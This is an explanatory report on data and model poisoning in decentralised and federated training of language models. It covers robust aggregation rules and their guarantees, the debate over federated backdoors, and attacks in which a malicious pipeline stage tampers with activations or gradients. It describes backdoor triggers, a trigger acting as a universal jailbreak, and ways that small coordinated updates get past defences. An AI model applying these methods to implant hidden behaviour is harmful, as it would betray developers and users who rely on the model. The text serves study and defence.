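# Poisoning risks when many untrusted parties contribute to training frontier models

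## How outsiders take part in training, and what poisoning means

Poisoning is an attack on an AI model during training. The attacker corrupts the data the model learns from, or the training computation, to change how the finished model behaves. Jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a finished model's rules, affects one conversation at a time. Poisoning puts a fault in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so everyone who uses the model gets the fault.

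The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, rely on outsiders for part of the training. They collect text that strangers wrote, hire people through outside platforms to compare model answers, and use customer ratings. Some smaller projects let strangers run part of the training computation over the internet. In many cases nobody has checked who these contributors are or what they want. A malicious few could implant behaviour that the developer never intended and would not notice.

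### The stages of training

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the token at each position in trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that the correct answers are already in the text. Developers therefore don't need to label the text and can use it in bulk without reading it. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues any text it receives and treats an instruction the same way.

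Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to respond to instructions. It still uses next-token prediction, but on examples that pair instructions with good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, was trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations from human annotators. Later systems often use millions of examples, some written by people and some by machines.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, or completions, to a set of prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For questions of taste, the score usually comes from a reward model. People mark the better answer in each of many pairs, and the reward model learns from these preference data to predict what people would prefer. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For mathematics or programming,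 an ordinary program can score answers by comparing them with a known answer or running the code against tests. Verma (2026) says in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on these later stages, that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgment. Developers combine these methods freely. The reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model, uses both checkable rewards and scores from another language model, over about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

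### Where outsiders come in

Text is the part of training open to the most outsiders. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than ten trillion tokens and lists among its sources Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and the company's own web crawler. Anyone who can publish a web page can hope to have it included in such a collection. The later stages of training are harder to reach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) states that tampering with fine-tuning or preference data requires access that an arbitrary person on the web lacks.

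But many people do have that access. The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 describes crowd workers, engaged through data-work platforms, who select preferred answers and test the models for safety. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning examples too, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that an adversary could infiltrate them. Ordinary users supply votes, and according to Anthropic's summary, chats they report through the thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training.

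Contributors can also supply the computation. Usually, each participant trains a full copy of the model on part of the data and sends back an update, which is a proposed change to the parameters. The training run then combines everyone's updates into a new shared model. In federated learning, the participants are typically phones or institutions that share only their updates, to keep their data private. In decentralised training, they are owners of computing hardware. Until a few years ago, the copies of a large model had to exchange so much information that only machines in one building could keep up. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer algorithms cut this traffic by up to a factor of 500. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 with many contributors over the internet, and its copies synchronised only once every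 38 minutes.

Training a model on machines that are far apart is not harmful in itself. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, but one company coordinated them all. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training. They reserve "decentralised" for runs on community hardware with no central coordinator, and concede that no project had fully reached that state by 2025. A looser definition of "decentralised", which requires only that the computers belong to different parties, fits existing projects better because most still have someone who scores or combines the work. Such a run may be open to anyone or limited to a list of participants the organisers have approved.

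If a model is too large for one participant's machine, the run can split it so that each participant holds a few consecutive layers and passes intermediate results to whoever holds the next ones. Honest participants can't outvote a malicious one unless they hold copies of the same layers. Outsiders can also generate completions for reinforcement learning and send back only text, which suits slow connections. Kryś and colleagues expect the later stages of training to suit scattered hardware especially well.

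These routes give an attacker different powers. A taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls model parameters, for instance by sending malicious updates. People who supply text, labels or votes influence the model only through the developer's own training procedure, and the developer can filter what they supply first. A contributor who sends updates supplies the parameter changes directly, and the other parties cannot tell from those numbers alone what data or computation produced them.

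### How one contributor moves an average

In the simplest case an update is a gradient. For each parameter it gives the rate at which the model's error would rise if that parameter rose, so training moves the parameter the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × average of the contributors' updates

or, for n contributors with updates u₁ to uₙ,

w′ = w − η · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

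If training takes a plain average of what contributors send, one malicious contributor can outweigh nine honest ones, because the average sets no limit on what each may send. For example, a parameter might start at 2.0, with each training step subtracting 0.1 times the average of ten contributors' gradients. If all ten send +1, the parameter moves to 1.9. If the tenth is malicious and sends −1, the average falls to 0.8 and the parameter moves to 1.92, which is slower progress but still in the right direction. If the tenth sends −9, the average is zero and the parameter does not move. If it sends −19, the average is −1 and the parameter moves to 2.1, as if all ten had sent −1.

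Capping every update to the range from −1 to +1 means the lone attacker can do no worse than 1.92, and using a median instead of the mean would ignore the outlier altogether. But an attacker can also do harm with updates of ordinary size. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest participants had images of only one digit, while the malicious participants had images of the digit 1 labeled as 7. With one malicious participant, the finished model read 35.9% of the 1s as 7s. With two, that rose to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

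The two attackers made up only a sixth of the twelve participants, but just one honest participant held any 1s, so where 1s were concerned the attackers outnumbered the honest side two to one. The experiment is an extreme case of honest contributors holding different data, and its model is tiny compared with a language model. But the mechanism does not depend on model size. An attacker has to outweigh only the honest contributors whose data bear on the behaviour under attack, and there may be none if the attack targets an input that never appears in honest data.

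Federated systems often weight each participant by the number of training examples it holds. Fung and colleagues point out that a participant can easily inflate this weight by generating more data or copying what it has.

### What an attacker may want

The crudest aim is to make the model perform badly on everything. NIST calls this an availability attack and observes that developers can usually detect it by watching standard measures such as accuracy, because the damage is large. In federated learning, it also tends to require control of a large percentage of the participants. A competitor or a vandal might be satisfied with that kind of damage, but a developer who sees the scores collapse can resume training from an earlier copy of the model.

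An attacker may instead want to shift the model's general behaviour while leaving it competent. For example, the model might become more willing to help with harmful requests, or more favourable to one product or party. Mathematics and coding benchmarks would not reveal this change. But the behaviour appears in ordinary use, so testers can find it if they ask about the right subject and can compare the answers with those of a clean model or an earlier version.

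A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or phrase. NIST dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the new label and misclassified any picture containing it. Two measurements describe the result. The attack success rate is the percentage of test inputs, normally ones containing the trigger, on which the implanted behaviour appears. Clean performance is how well the model does on everything else. An attacker wants it to stay close to that of an unpoisoned model to avoid suspicion (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*).

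Ordinary tests measure how a model performs when the trigger is absent. A tester who does not know the trigger will almost never type it by chance, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, so asking more ordinary questions adds very little assurance. Developers can also try to reconstruct the trigger from the model or inspect the model's internal workings, but NIST notes that researchers built most of these defences for image classifiers with fixed visual patterns as triggers. Filtering the training data works better when the poison makes up a fairly large fraction of it, so an attacker who needs little poison is also harder to catch. Backdoors that the tests miss can survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training, although most of those planted through federated updates fade once the compromised participants stop taking part.

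The boundary between a general shift and a backdoor is blurry. Fendley and colleagues include attacks in which a whole subject, such as political issues, replaces a secret word. A model that slants its answers on one obscure subject behaves normally in nearly every test, but anyone who raised the subject would see the slant.

### What counts as misaligned behaviour

Misaligned behaviour here means behaviour that the developer tried to train out of the model or that works against the person using it. A model can behave this way without having goals of its own. NIST gives the example of a trigger phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak, making a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Misaligned behaviour also includes supplying malicious code and giving slanted answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which attackers made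 a code-search tool return vulnerable programs. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, can cause harm beyond the text they produce, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines whether poisoned web text can lead a deployed agent to take a harmful action.

Many experiments measure a simpler effect, such as a misread digit or a burst of nonsense, because it is easy to count. Producing that effect proves that the attacker can influence the model, but it is weaker evidence that the same share of malicious contributions could implant a habit that safety training works against.

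### What a minority is a minority of

The malicious share of a training run can be measured in identities, computing power or training examples, and the three figures can differ widely. For example, an attacker who owns three of a run's hundred accounts holds 3% of the identities, but might do 20% of the computation if those accounts have unusually powerful hardware. If examples are spread in proportion to computing power and the attacker corrupts one in ten of those it receives, 2% of all examples are poisoned. A guarantee against "up to a third malicious" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which share it means.

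Identities are the least reliable measure, because one person can pose as many. John Douceur named this practice in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that no large open network can rule it out without a trusted authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a separate party. A network can instead require every identity to prove that it has some scarce resource, for instance by solving a computational puzzle, but an attacker with fifty times the resources of the weakest participant can still pass as fifty participants. The tests must also happen at the same time, or the attacker can use the same machine to pass them one after another under new names.

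Douceur also worked out that if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities and each attacker can present g identities, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad participants. With φ at one third and g at ten, the system can tolerate one bad participant in thirty.

A training run that requires real computation from each participant sets a resource test of this kind, provided that it checks the work. Fake identities then cost money, and the attacker's share of identities falls towards its share of computing power. Paid annotators must pass any identity checks their platform makes, though an attacker may create false accounts or take over honest ones. Members of the public need only an account to vote, and an account may cost almost nothing. Publishing text on the web requires no membership, and one person can publish any number of pages.

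Each measured case therefore has to specify how large a malicious share an attacker needs, the unit in which that share is counted, the behaviour the attacker wants to implant, and the safeguards in place.

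## Robust averaging in federated learning: what the theorems guarantee

Most of the theory on malicious contributors comes from federated learning and concerns the step in which a server combines the updates that contributors send. In each round, n contributors send an update, and m of them may send anything, but the server does not know which ones. The malicious share is the fraction of contributors δ = m/n. Researchers call these m contributors Byzantine, a term from distributed computing that covers broken hardware as well as malice. Many proofs also assume that the attackers can see every honest update and coordinate, which is more than a real attacker could usually do.

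### Why an average fails against one contributor

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one Byzantine contributor can set an average to any value, not just reverse it as in the earlier example with ten contributors. To make the average of n updates equal some vector U, the attacker sends n × U minus the sum of everyone else's updates. The same approach works against any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would first have to know who the attacker was.

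One defence is to use the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this stops a single attacker but not two working together. One attacker sends an extreme update, which pulls the average of all the updates away from the honest ones. The other sends an update at that shifted average, and the server chooses it.

### Four rules that limit a minority

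Robust aggregation combines updates using a rule that limits the effect of a minority of arbitrary ones. Blanchard and colleagues proposed one such rule, Krum. For each of the n updates, the server adds up the squared distances from that update to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, where m is the number of arbitrary updates the rule is meant to tolerate. It then uses the update with the smallest total and discards the rest. An extreme update does not distort the choice because it is not among the nearest neighbours of any honest update.

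For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n proposed values for each parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops the m largest and m smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Norm clipping, or norm bounding, keeps the average but first shrinks any update whose norm, or length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), exceeds a limit, without changing the update's direction. The organisers of Covenant-72B, a large model that anyone could help to train, used a related step, normalising the updates.

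Suppose five contributors send updates for a model with two parameters. The four honest ones send (0.9, 2.1), (1.0, 2.0), (1.1, 1.8) and (1.0, 2.1), which average (1.0, 2.0). The fifth sends (−9, 12). The average of all five is (−1.0, 4.0), so the first parameter moves the wrong way and the second moves twice as far as it should. To find the median, the server sorts the first values as −9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and takes 1.0, then sorts the second values as 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 12 and takes 2.1. The malicious update has a length of 15, and clipping it to a maximum length of 2.5 shrinks it to (−1.5, 2.0) before averaging.

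| Rule | Combined update | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (−1.0, 4.0) | 2.83 |
| Median of each parameter | (1.0, 2.1) | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | (0.97, 2.07) | 0.07 |
| Krum | (1.0, 2.1) | 0.10 |
| Average after clipping to length 2.5 | (0.5, 2.0) | 0.50 |

Clipping does worse than the other three robust rules here because it still counts the malicious update, scaled down to a normal size. But it takes no more computing time than an average, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates. It also keeps something from every honest contributor. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. The average, the trimmed mean and clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2% and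 Krum only 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages several well-placed updates instead of using one, reached 86.2%.

### The standard guarantee

Theorists now usually express the strength of a rule through a single number, κ. A rule is robust in this sense if, whatever the attackers send,

‖combined update − honest average‖² ≤ κ × (spread of the honest updates),

where the spread is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. The guarantee requires that fewer than half of the contributors be malicious. With an honest majority, the median of any parameter always lies between two honest values. Once attackers make up half, they can send a complete set of updates that looks as consistent as the honest set, and the server has no way to decide which half to believe.

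Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires 2m + 2 < n, where m of the n contributors are malicious, which is slightly more than an honest majority. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of Multi-Krum, raising the tolerance to m < n/2, the most any rule can reach. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that κ = 6(1 + m/(n − 2m)) for a similarly adapted Krum. This gives a κ of 6.75 when 10% of contributors are malicious, 18 at 40%, and 153 at 49%.

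These bounds are loose. If the server picked an honest contributor at random, its expected squared error would equal the spread, which corresponds to a κ of 1. Krum's bound is still 6 when there are no attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* remedies this by adding a preliminary step in which the server replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours. After that step, κ is of order m/n for all the standard rules, which is the best possible.

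An error in the combined update matters only relative to the size of the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum moves the model in a useful direction on average if the honest updates are not too noisy. By their formula, with 100 contributors of whom ten are malicious, an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient must be less than about a twentieth of the gradient's length. Participants can reduce the noise by using more examples per update. But the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so if the noise stays constant, the condition eventually fails.

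*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters, because small errors in each parameter add up. An error of 0.001 in each of a billion parameters amounts to a distance of about 32. Statisticians have found rules that avoid this growth. The filtering rule that Zhu and colleagues tested takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, which is 10²⁷ for a billion parameters, though they cite ways to reduce this to the time a median takes.

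### When honest contributors differ

The honest updates in the example above were nearly identical, but in federated learning they often differ a great deal because participants hold different data. This variation, called heterogeneity, can make robust averaging inaccurate even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give the case of participants who alternately hold +1 and −1. The average is about 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1.

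In one test, 20 honest participants trained a classifier of handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different participants held different digits. Averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. Models trained with the robust rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. In another test, five of 25 participants were malicious and only repeated one honest participant's update. Averaging still reached 92.73%, but the median fell to 64.27% and Krum to 37.33%. No filter that checked each update separately could have caught the attackers, because their updates were identical to an honest one.

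Bucketing is a partial remedy. The server randomly sorts the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less from each other than the individual updates do. With groups of two, the median recovered to 78.60% in the copying test and Krum to 53.15%. However, one malicious update corrupts its whole group's average, so with groups of two, the share of corrupted groups can be twice the share of malicious contributors.

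No remedy removes the problem entirely. Suppose 90 of 100 contributors propose the value 0 for some parameter and ten propose 10. The honest average is 0 if the ten are attackers, and 1 if they are honest people with unusual data. The server receives the same hundred numbers in both cases, so any value it outputs will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, however much computing time it uses.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about training as a whole. Let F be the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) over the honest contributors, Fᵢ the loss of contributor i, and F* the lowest value F can take. For any training algorithm, there are n loss functions with these properties: at least (1 − δ)n of them belong to honest contributors, the honest ones are 1-smooth and μ-strongly convex, and at every setting x of the parameters

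average over honest i of ‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ ζ²,

yet the algorithm's output satisfies

E[F(output) − F*] ≥ Ω(δζ²/μ) and E‖∇F(output)‖² ≥ Ω(δζ²).

Here ∇ denotes the gradient, E the expected value over any randomness in the algorithm, and Ω(·) "at least some fixed constant times". The two technical conditions make the losses bowl-shaped, with gradients that change gradually and a curvature of at least μ, so the floor exists even when the problem is well behaved. The floor is proportional to the malicious share δ and to the spread ζ² of the honest gradients, so it disappears if either is zero.

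The example of the hundred contributors shows why the share of attackers is multiplied by the spread of honest proposals. If a share δ of contributors propose the value a and everyone else proposes 0, the honest average is δa when everyone is honest and 0 when those proposing a are attackers. Any estimate therefore has a squared error of at least δ²a²/4 in one of the two cases. When everyone is honest, the spread is δ(1 − δ)a², so for small δ this minimum error is about δ/4 times the spread.

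This is a worst-case result. For some set of honest contributors, every algorithm is left with this error, but a particular training run may do much better. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that their own method comes within a constant factor of this lower bound, and they found that the bound falls to zero if the model is large enough for a single setting of its parameters to fit every honest contributor's data. In that case, the honest gradients all shrink to zero as training proceeds, so they differ less and less and attackers stand out. Training can then reach the true optimum as long as the malicious share is small enough.

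### Newer bounds

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, extended the lower bound from the final error to the amount of computation. They split the error into a permanent part, which attackers cause and which never falls below the order of √δ × ζ for a given quality of rule, and a part ε that shrinks with more training. For losses that need not be bowl-shaped, as in neural networks, the number of gradients each contributor must compute to reach a given ε is at least of the order of

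LD × [ρδσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((1 − δ)nε⁴) + 1/ε²],

where L measures how quickly gradients change, D is how far the starting loss lies above the minimum, σ² is the noise in each honest gradient and ρ describes the quality of the aggregation rule. The middle term falls as more honest contributors join, as one would expect when people share work. The first does not depend on n at all. If a fixed fraction of newcomers is malicious, a larger run therefore stops getting faster at some point. Shi and colleagues also designed methods that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors, so the bounds can hardly be improved.

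The tolerable share of malicious contributors can drop well below half when honest contributors disagree more strongly the further the model is from its optimum. An earlier result puts the limit at 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the disagreement grows, so the limit is a third when B = 1 and a sixth when B = 2. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) calculated the disagreement from the data instead of assuming a value for it. They found that in regression problems B² is inversely proportional to the number of fresh examples each contributor uses per round, so any share below half is tolerable with enough examples. The permanent error remains because no single model can fit contributors whose true models differ.

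*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), from the same group, removes the permanent term by giving up the single shared model. Each participant trains its own final layer and shares only the layers beneath it. The proof assumes that one set of lower layers suits every participant and that participants fit their own final layers exactly. This approach could work for a group of hospitals, but it is less useful for a chat model that serves everyone with the same parameters.

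Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, re-examined centred clipping, a method that limits each update's distance from a running estimate. Karimireddy and colleagues had recommended it for practical use. Wang, Sheng and colleagues proved that outliers lying mostly on one side pull the result away from the honest average, even when the server starts from exactly the right value, and that this bias grows with data heterogeneity and the share of malicious contributors. They proposed a rule that ignores any update beyond a certain distance. It did better in most of their tests, on three small image collections, but such a rule can also exclude an honest contributor with very unusual data.

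### Why a small average error leaves room for a backdoor

All these guarantees concern either the distance from the honest average update or the average loss on honest data. A backdoor changes behaviour on inputs that hardly affect either. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, a model that misbehaves every time it appears has an average error rate only 0.0001 percentage points higher. If no honest contributor's data contain the trigger, a clean model and a backdoored one can have the same loss on honest data, so a proof that training converges to the minimum of that loss does not rule out a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues say that their work concerns overall accuracy, and they describe backdoors under heterogeneity as an open problem.

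The limit on each round's error gives some protection by restricting how far attackers can push the model in one round. But small pushes in the same direction add up over many rounds, and attackers can make them without sending outliers. Suppose five honest contributors propose −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for one parameter. The median is 0. If two attackers both propose 0.1, the median of the seven values becomes 0.1, even though the attackers' values are well inside the honest range.

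In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) built an attack that exploits this weakness. It makes small changes to many parameters and stays within the range of honest updates, whereas earlier defences assumed that an attacker has to make large changes to some parameters. With 20% of the participants corrupted, the attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR10 model by 50%. The same share was enough to put backdoors into models for CIFAR10 and for handwritten digits without hurting accuracy. The attack got past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combines the two and was designed to withstand nearly a quarter of participants being malicious. It also worked when all participants drew their data from the same source, the easiest case for the theory, and the attackers needed to know only their own data.

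A later defence exploits the fact that attackers push in the same direction every round, while the random noise in an honest contributor's updates changes direction. If each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients, most of the noise cancels, leaving less to hide the attackers' push. Karimireddy and colleagues found that this helped against the attack by Baruch and colleagues, but was not enough when participants' data differed, because those differences do not cancel over time. They found that combining running averages with bucketing worked better, but they measured accuracy, so the result does not show whether the combination stops backdoors.

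### The dispute over backdoors in federated learning

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2018) had already warned of backdoor attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that the paper's attack on a next-word prediction model trained by plain averaging succeeded on more than 90% of the backdoor task. Baruch and colleagues note that the attack needed only a few corrupted participants but depended on participants having different data.

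Sun and colleagues replied in 2019 with *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, which found that clipping updates and adding a little random noise to the result helped considerably. Clipping prevents one participant from overwriting the shared model in a single round, and noise blurs small changes that honest data do not reinforce. Wang and colleagues answered in 2020 with *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. They targeted inputs from the tail of the distribution, which are so unusual that honest participants have almost no examples of them. Honest updates therefore barely correct the implanted behaviour. The mislabelled 1s in Fung and colleagues' digit experiment were so effective for the same reason.

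Stronger defences against backdoors exist, but they reduce accuracy. Fung and colleagues propose giving less weight to participants whose updates are suspiciously alike, which assumes that honest participants' updates differ. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite very high performance losses for this method. Another method, CRFL, certifies individual predictions by proving that an attack below a certain size could not have changed them. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' CIFAR10 comparison, CRFL reached 64.1% accuracy, against 86.6% for an ordinary average.

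Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that this literature did not reflect real systems. Published attacks on overall accuracy typically assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of them would control 250 million devices. They argued that an attacker would control at most 0.1% of participants if it could only tamper with the data on a device, and at most 0.01% if it had to break into the device to send arbitrary updates. For the keyboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones. At the $25 per device they assumed, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app.

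At such shares, the attacks they tested reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on three data sets if the server used any of three robust rules. Plain clipping protected the model about as well as the more elaborate rules. They also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious. These attacks had no effect on accuracy under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and reduced it by less than five percentage points under clipping.

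Their most surprising claim, that even an unprotected average holds up, is less convincing, and it runs contrary to what Blanchard and colleagues' proof would suggest. Much of this apparent robustness comes from the server inviting few participants per round. In their largest test it picked 50 of 34,000, so at a malicious share of 0.01% an attacker took part in roughly one round in 200. But they scored each run by the highest accuracy it reached in any round, so a model that an attacker wrecked late in training would still score well. They acknowledge that a single arbitrary update can prevent any further learning. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the loss on handwritten characters, ten points in the introduction and about two in the results. The case for simple clipping does not depend on this claim.

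The objection is persuasive for the systems and attacks it covers, but it mostly doesn't address backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy. In an appendix, they concede that mislabelled data can insert a backdoor into federated learning despite state-of-the-art defences, even though the same kind of mislabelling has no effect on overall accuracy. They also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, and they advise any operator that can't to fix this before using federated learning. The operator of an open training run can't safely make that assumption. In a run with 50 participants, even one malicious participant is 2% of the total, which is 200 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for altered updates.

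### Whether large models can be made safe at all

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) are far more pessimistic in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. They argue that because large models learn from the data of many different, unverified users, training them securely is at least as hard as estimating an average securely, and that nobody can do the latter accurately. They conclude that the developer must choose between accuracy and security.

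Their central theorem on poisoning uses the same ambiguity as the heterogeneity floor. Suppose honest updates can lie anywhere within a distance Δ of zero. Then no rule can guarantee a squared error of at most

m²Δ² / (2(n − m)²).

In the proof, n − m updates sit at one extreme point and m at the opposite one. The honest group could be everyone at the first point, or it could include everyone at the second. The honest averages in these two cases are 2mΔ/(n − m) apart, so any answer must miss one of them by at least half that distance.

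El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model of 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand. They expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, and conclude that the squared error cannot be made smaller than 10⁶. This corresponds to a distance of a thousand units, while the honest updates in this example can be a million units long. A thousandth of the users can thus shift the result by about a thousandth of Δ, which rules out perfect security. Whether such a small shift is dangerous depends on its direction. The theorem does not address the model's behaviour, so it does not show whether the attacker can implant a backdoor.

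The argument also treats poisoned data and malicious updates alike. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that the two are equally powerful, but it covers personalised linear and logistic regression under convexity assumptions, which neural networks do not meet. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the equivalence holds in general. Some calculations inside a model can only produce gradients of 0 or 1, whatever the data, while someone who controls the update can enter any number. For poisoned text, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the attacker's share.

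How much honest users disagree is partly an empirical question. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right that people would finish a sentence such as "vaccines are" in different ways, so no single prediction can match them all. But they also say that large models work best when they memorise their training data completely. If a model could fit every honest user's data at once, it would meet the condition under which Karimireddy and colleagues' floor disappears. Language models probably fall in between. They can reconcile some conflicting examples by using the surrounding text to work out what kind of writer they are imitating, but they do not fit trillions of tokens perfectly.

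Their assumption about malicious users is easier to defend for public data than for phones. They call it extremely optimistic to assume that only one user in a thousand is malicious, and cite the six billion fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider one in a thousand the largest share that an attacker could reach by tampering with data on devices. Both may be right, since opening an account costs far less than taking over a phone that the operator can check.

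El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be made secure if a majority of contributors are honest and each has plenty of data from the same source. Few federated systems meet that condition, but an organiser of decentralised training can come close by distributing the data to contributors. Karimireddy and colleagues mention volunteer computing as a case where a server that holds the whole data set can overcome heterogeneity. Such a server can also recompute part of a contributor's work and compare the results, which removes the need to guess whether an unusual update is malicious.

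## One malicious participant in the shared fine-tuning of a chat model

Robust averaging compares several proposals for the same parameters. But some decentralised runs use pipeline parallelism, in which each participant trains a different part of the model, so there is only one proposal for each parameter. This can give one malicious participant sole control of a large part of the model. In 2026, researchers used such a position to implant a backdoor in a small chat model during fine-tuning.

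### How a pipeline divides a model

A language model is a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. A pipeline groups consecutive layers into stages and assigns each stage to a different participant. With four stages, the model's output for an input x is

output = f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))),

where f₁ is the computation of stage 1, f₂ that of stage 2, and so on. The holder of stage 1 turns the text into numbers called activations and sends them to stage 2, which transforms them and sends the result to stage 3. Stage 4 predicts the next token and calculates the loss. Gradients then travel back along the same route. Each participant uses the gradient it receives to update its own layers, and passes a gradient on to the stage before.

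Suppose each stage multiplies its input by one parameter, and the four parameters are 2, 3, 1 and 0.5. An input of 1 becomes 2, then 6, then 6, then 3. If the participant holding stage 2 sends −6 instead of 6, the final output is −3. The participant holding stage 3 can't detect this, because it doesn't know stage 2's input or parameter. Taking the median of the four participants' outputs wouldn't help, since honest participants send different numbers anyway. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this a "lack of comparable values".

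An organiser can assign several participants to the same stage, each with its own copy of the layers. The copies should have nearly the same parameters, so robust aggregation can combine those, but it can't combine their activations, which differ because each copy processes different text. Lu and colleagues add that most organisers have the resources for only one pipeline.

Organisers accept this exposure because pipelines make it much cheaper to take part. When everyone must hold the whole model, the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that the hardware for one participant in Covenant-72B costs about $50 an hour. His company, Macrocosmos, split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages, each of which ran on a single older graphics processor at $1.25 an hour. The company has not yet opened training at that scale to untrusted parties.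 Its first open launch, in June 2025, used a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages and failed almost immediately, which Cruz attributes to overload and adversarial attacks.

The start-up Pluralis has since completed an open run in which 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors, helped train a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). The model had seven stages, with several copies of each. A gatekeeping service verified the software package of anyone who joined, and only Pluralis's own machines calculated the averages that kept the copies of a stage in agreement. These were weighted means, which limit a malicious copy's influence far less than a median would, so protection against malicious contributors depended heavily on the software check.

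### Sabotage that shows in the loss

The simplest attack for a malicious stage is to send wrong numbers. Lu and colleagues tested this on language models split across six machines. They assumed that the first and last stages, held by the data owner, were honest, and made one stage in between malicious. That stage either reversed the sign of the activations it sent forward or replaced the gradients it sent back with random noise.

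They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. When the stage tampered at a rate of 70%, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.8 to 87, depending on the model, the data and the type of tampering. They write of a factor above 200, but the largest in their results is 87. An organiser who watched the loss would notice most of these attacks but might not know which stage was responsible.

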